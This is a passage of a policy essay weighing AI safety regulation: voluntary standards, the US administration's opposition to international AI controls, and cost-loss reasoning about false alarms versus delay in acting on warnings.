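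Some officials favour starting with standards that companies could largely police themselves and leaving a formal agreement for later. This is reasonable if the government uses the time to write the compulsory rules and agree on what would trigger them. Without such a trigger, companies might abandon a voluntary standard once they found it expensive.

Companies have been willing to endorse general principles. The Associated Press article *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* reports that representatives of Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic were present when the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity, published ten principles on 4 December. One is permanent human control of AI, which is too general to determine when a company should pause a training run.

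### The American position

The US administration had set out its opposition to new international controls before AISI wrote its letter. In September it asked the G20 not to create any new institutions for governing AI, according to Stan's *US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* (2026). The American "Carolina Principles", described in Mint's *AI rules vs innovation*, would reserve new regulation for genuinely novel issues. Trump wrote the same month that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Associated Press' *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reports that he blamed efforts to limit the technology on a conspiracy.

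The administration has a serious argument against restrictions. It regards winning the AI race against China as a matter of national security, so it counts lost ground as part of the cost of any restriction. If controls would cost the United States $500 billion and avert a $5 trillion loss, they are worth imposing only if the chance of that loss without them is above 10%. AISI gave no probability to compare with that threshold. The cost would be higher if China ignored the controls.

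The argument is much weaker against inexpensive measures such as testing models and sharing incident reports. These need not slow American companies much, and they would help the administration find out whether it is right. WSOC-TV puts the budget of the American counterpart to AISI at about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's. A government that doubts a warning has as much reason to pay for better evidence as one that believes it, as long as the evidence could change its mind.

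The Carolina Principles leave some room for agreement. An AI system that built its successor without human involvement would surely count as a novel issue, and existing national bodies could adopt AISI's standards without a new institution. But Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, quotes Trump's call to leave AI "exactly where it is" and contrasts it even with Chinese leader Xi Jinping's stance. Britain could achieve less alone if companies could move their riskiest work to a country with fewer rules.

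### False alarms and delay

Officials who follow the cost-loss rule will often prepare for events that don't happen. If they act every time the probability is 0.8%, the event will follow about one time in 125. After 50 such decisions about unrelated hazards, there is a 67% chance that none of the events has occurred, even if every probability was right. To judge a decision fairly, auditors have to look at what officials knew when they made it.

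The public will still notice 50 warnings and no disasters, and if people stop cooperating, the next measure will do less good. For example, if distrust led fewer people to come forward for testing, and this halved the damage that the £40 million laboratory programme could avert, the programme's threshold would double to 1.6%, above the whole range of estimates. Issuers should therefore save public warnings for cases where the public can act on them. Officials can make many preparations without a public warning.

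False alarms are easier to see than the harm from delay. A government that buys unnecessary laboratories has to justify the purchase, but if it waits and gets lucky, it has nothing to justify. This gives ministers a reason to wait even when the odds favour acting. Just after a disaster or a frightening incident, they face the opposite pressure, and doing something visible can seem safer than asking whether it will work.

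Whether it is worse to act on a false alarm or to wait too long depends mainly on the measure. Delaying a review of old computer systems by a few months is probably worse than doing one because of a false alarm, since the review is cheap and the systems need attention anyway. A compulsory halt to AI research based on a false alarm could deprive people of new medicines and give an advantage to less careful developers, so a government should want much stronger evidence first. It should still draft the law and decide what evidence would justify a halt, because Parliament could need months to pass a law that officials might have to use within days.
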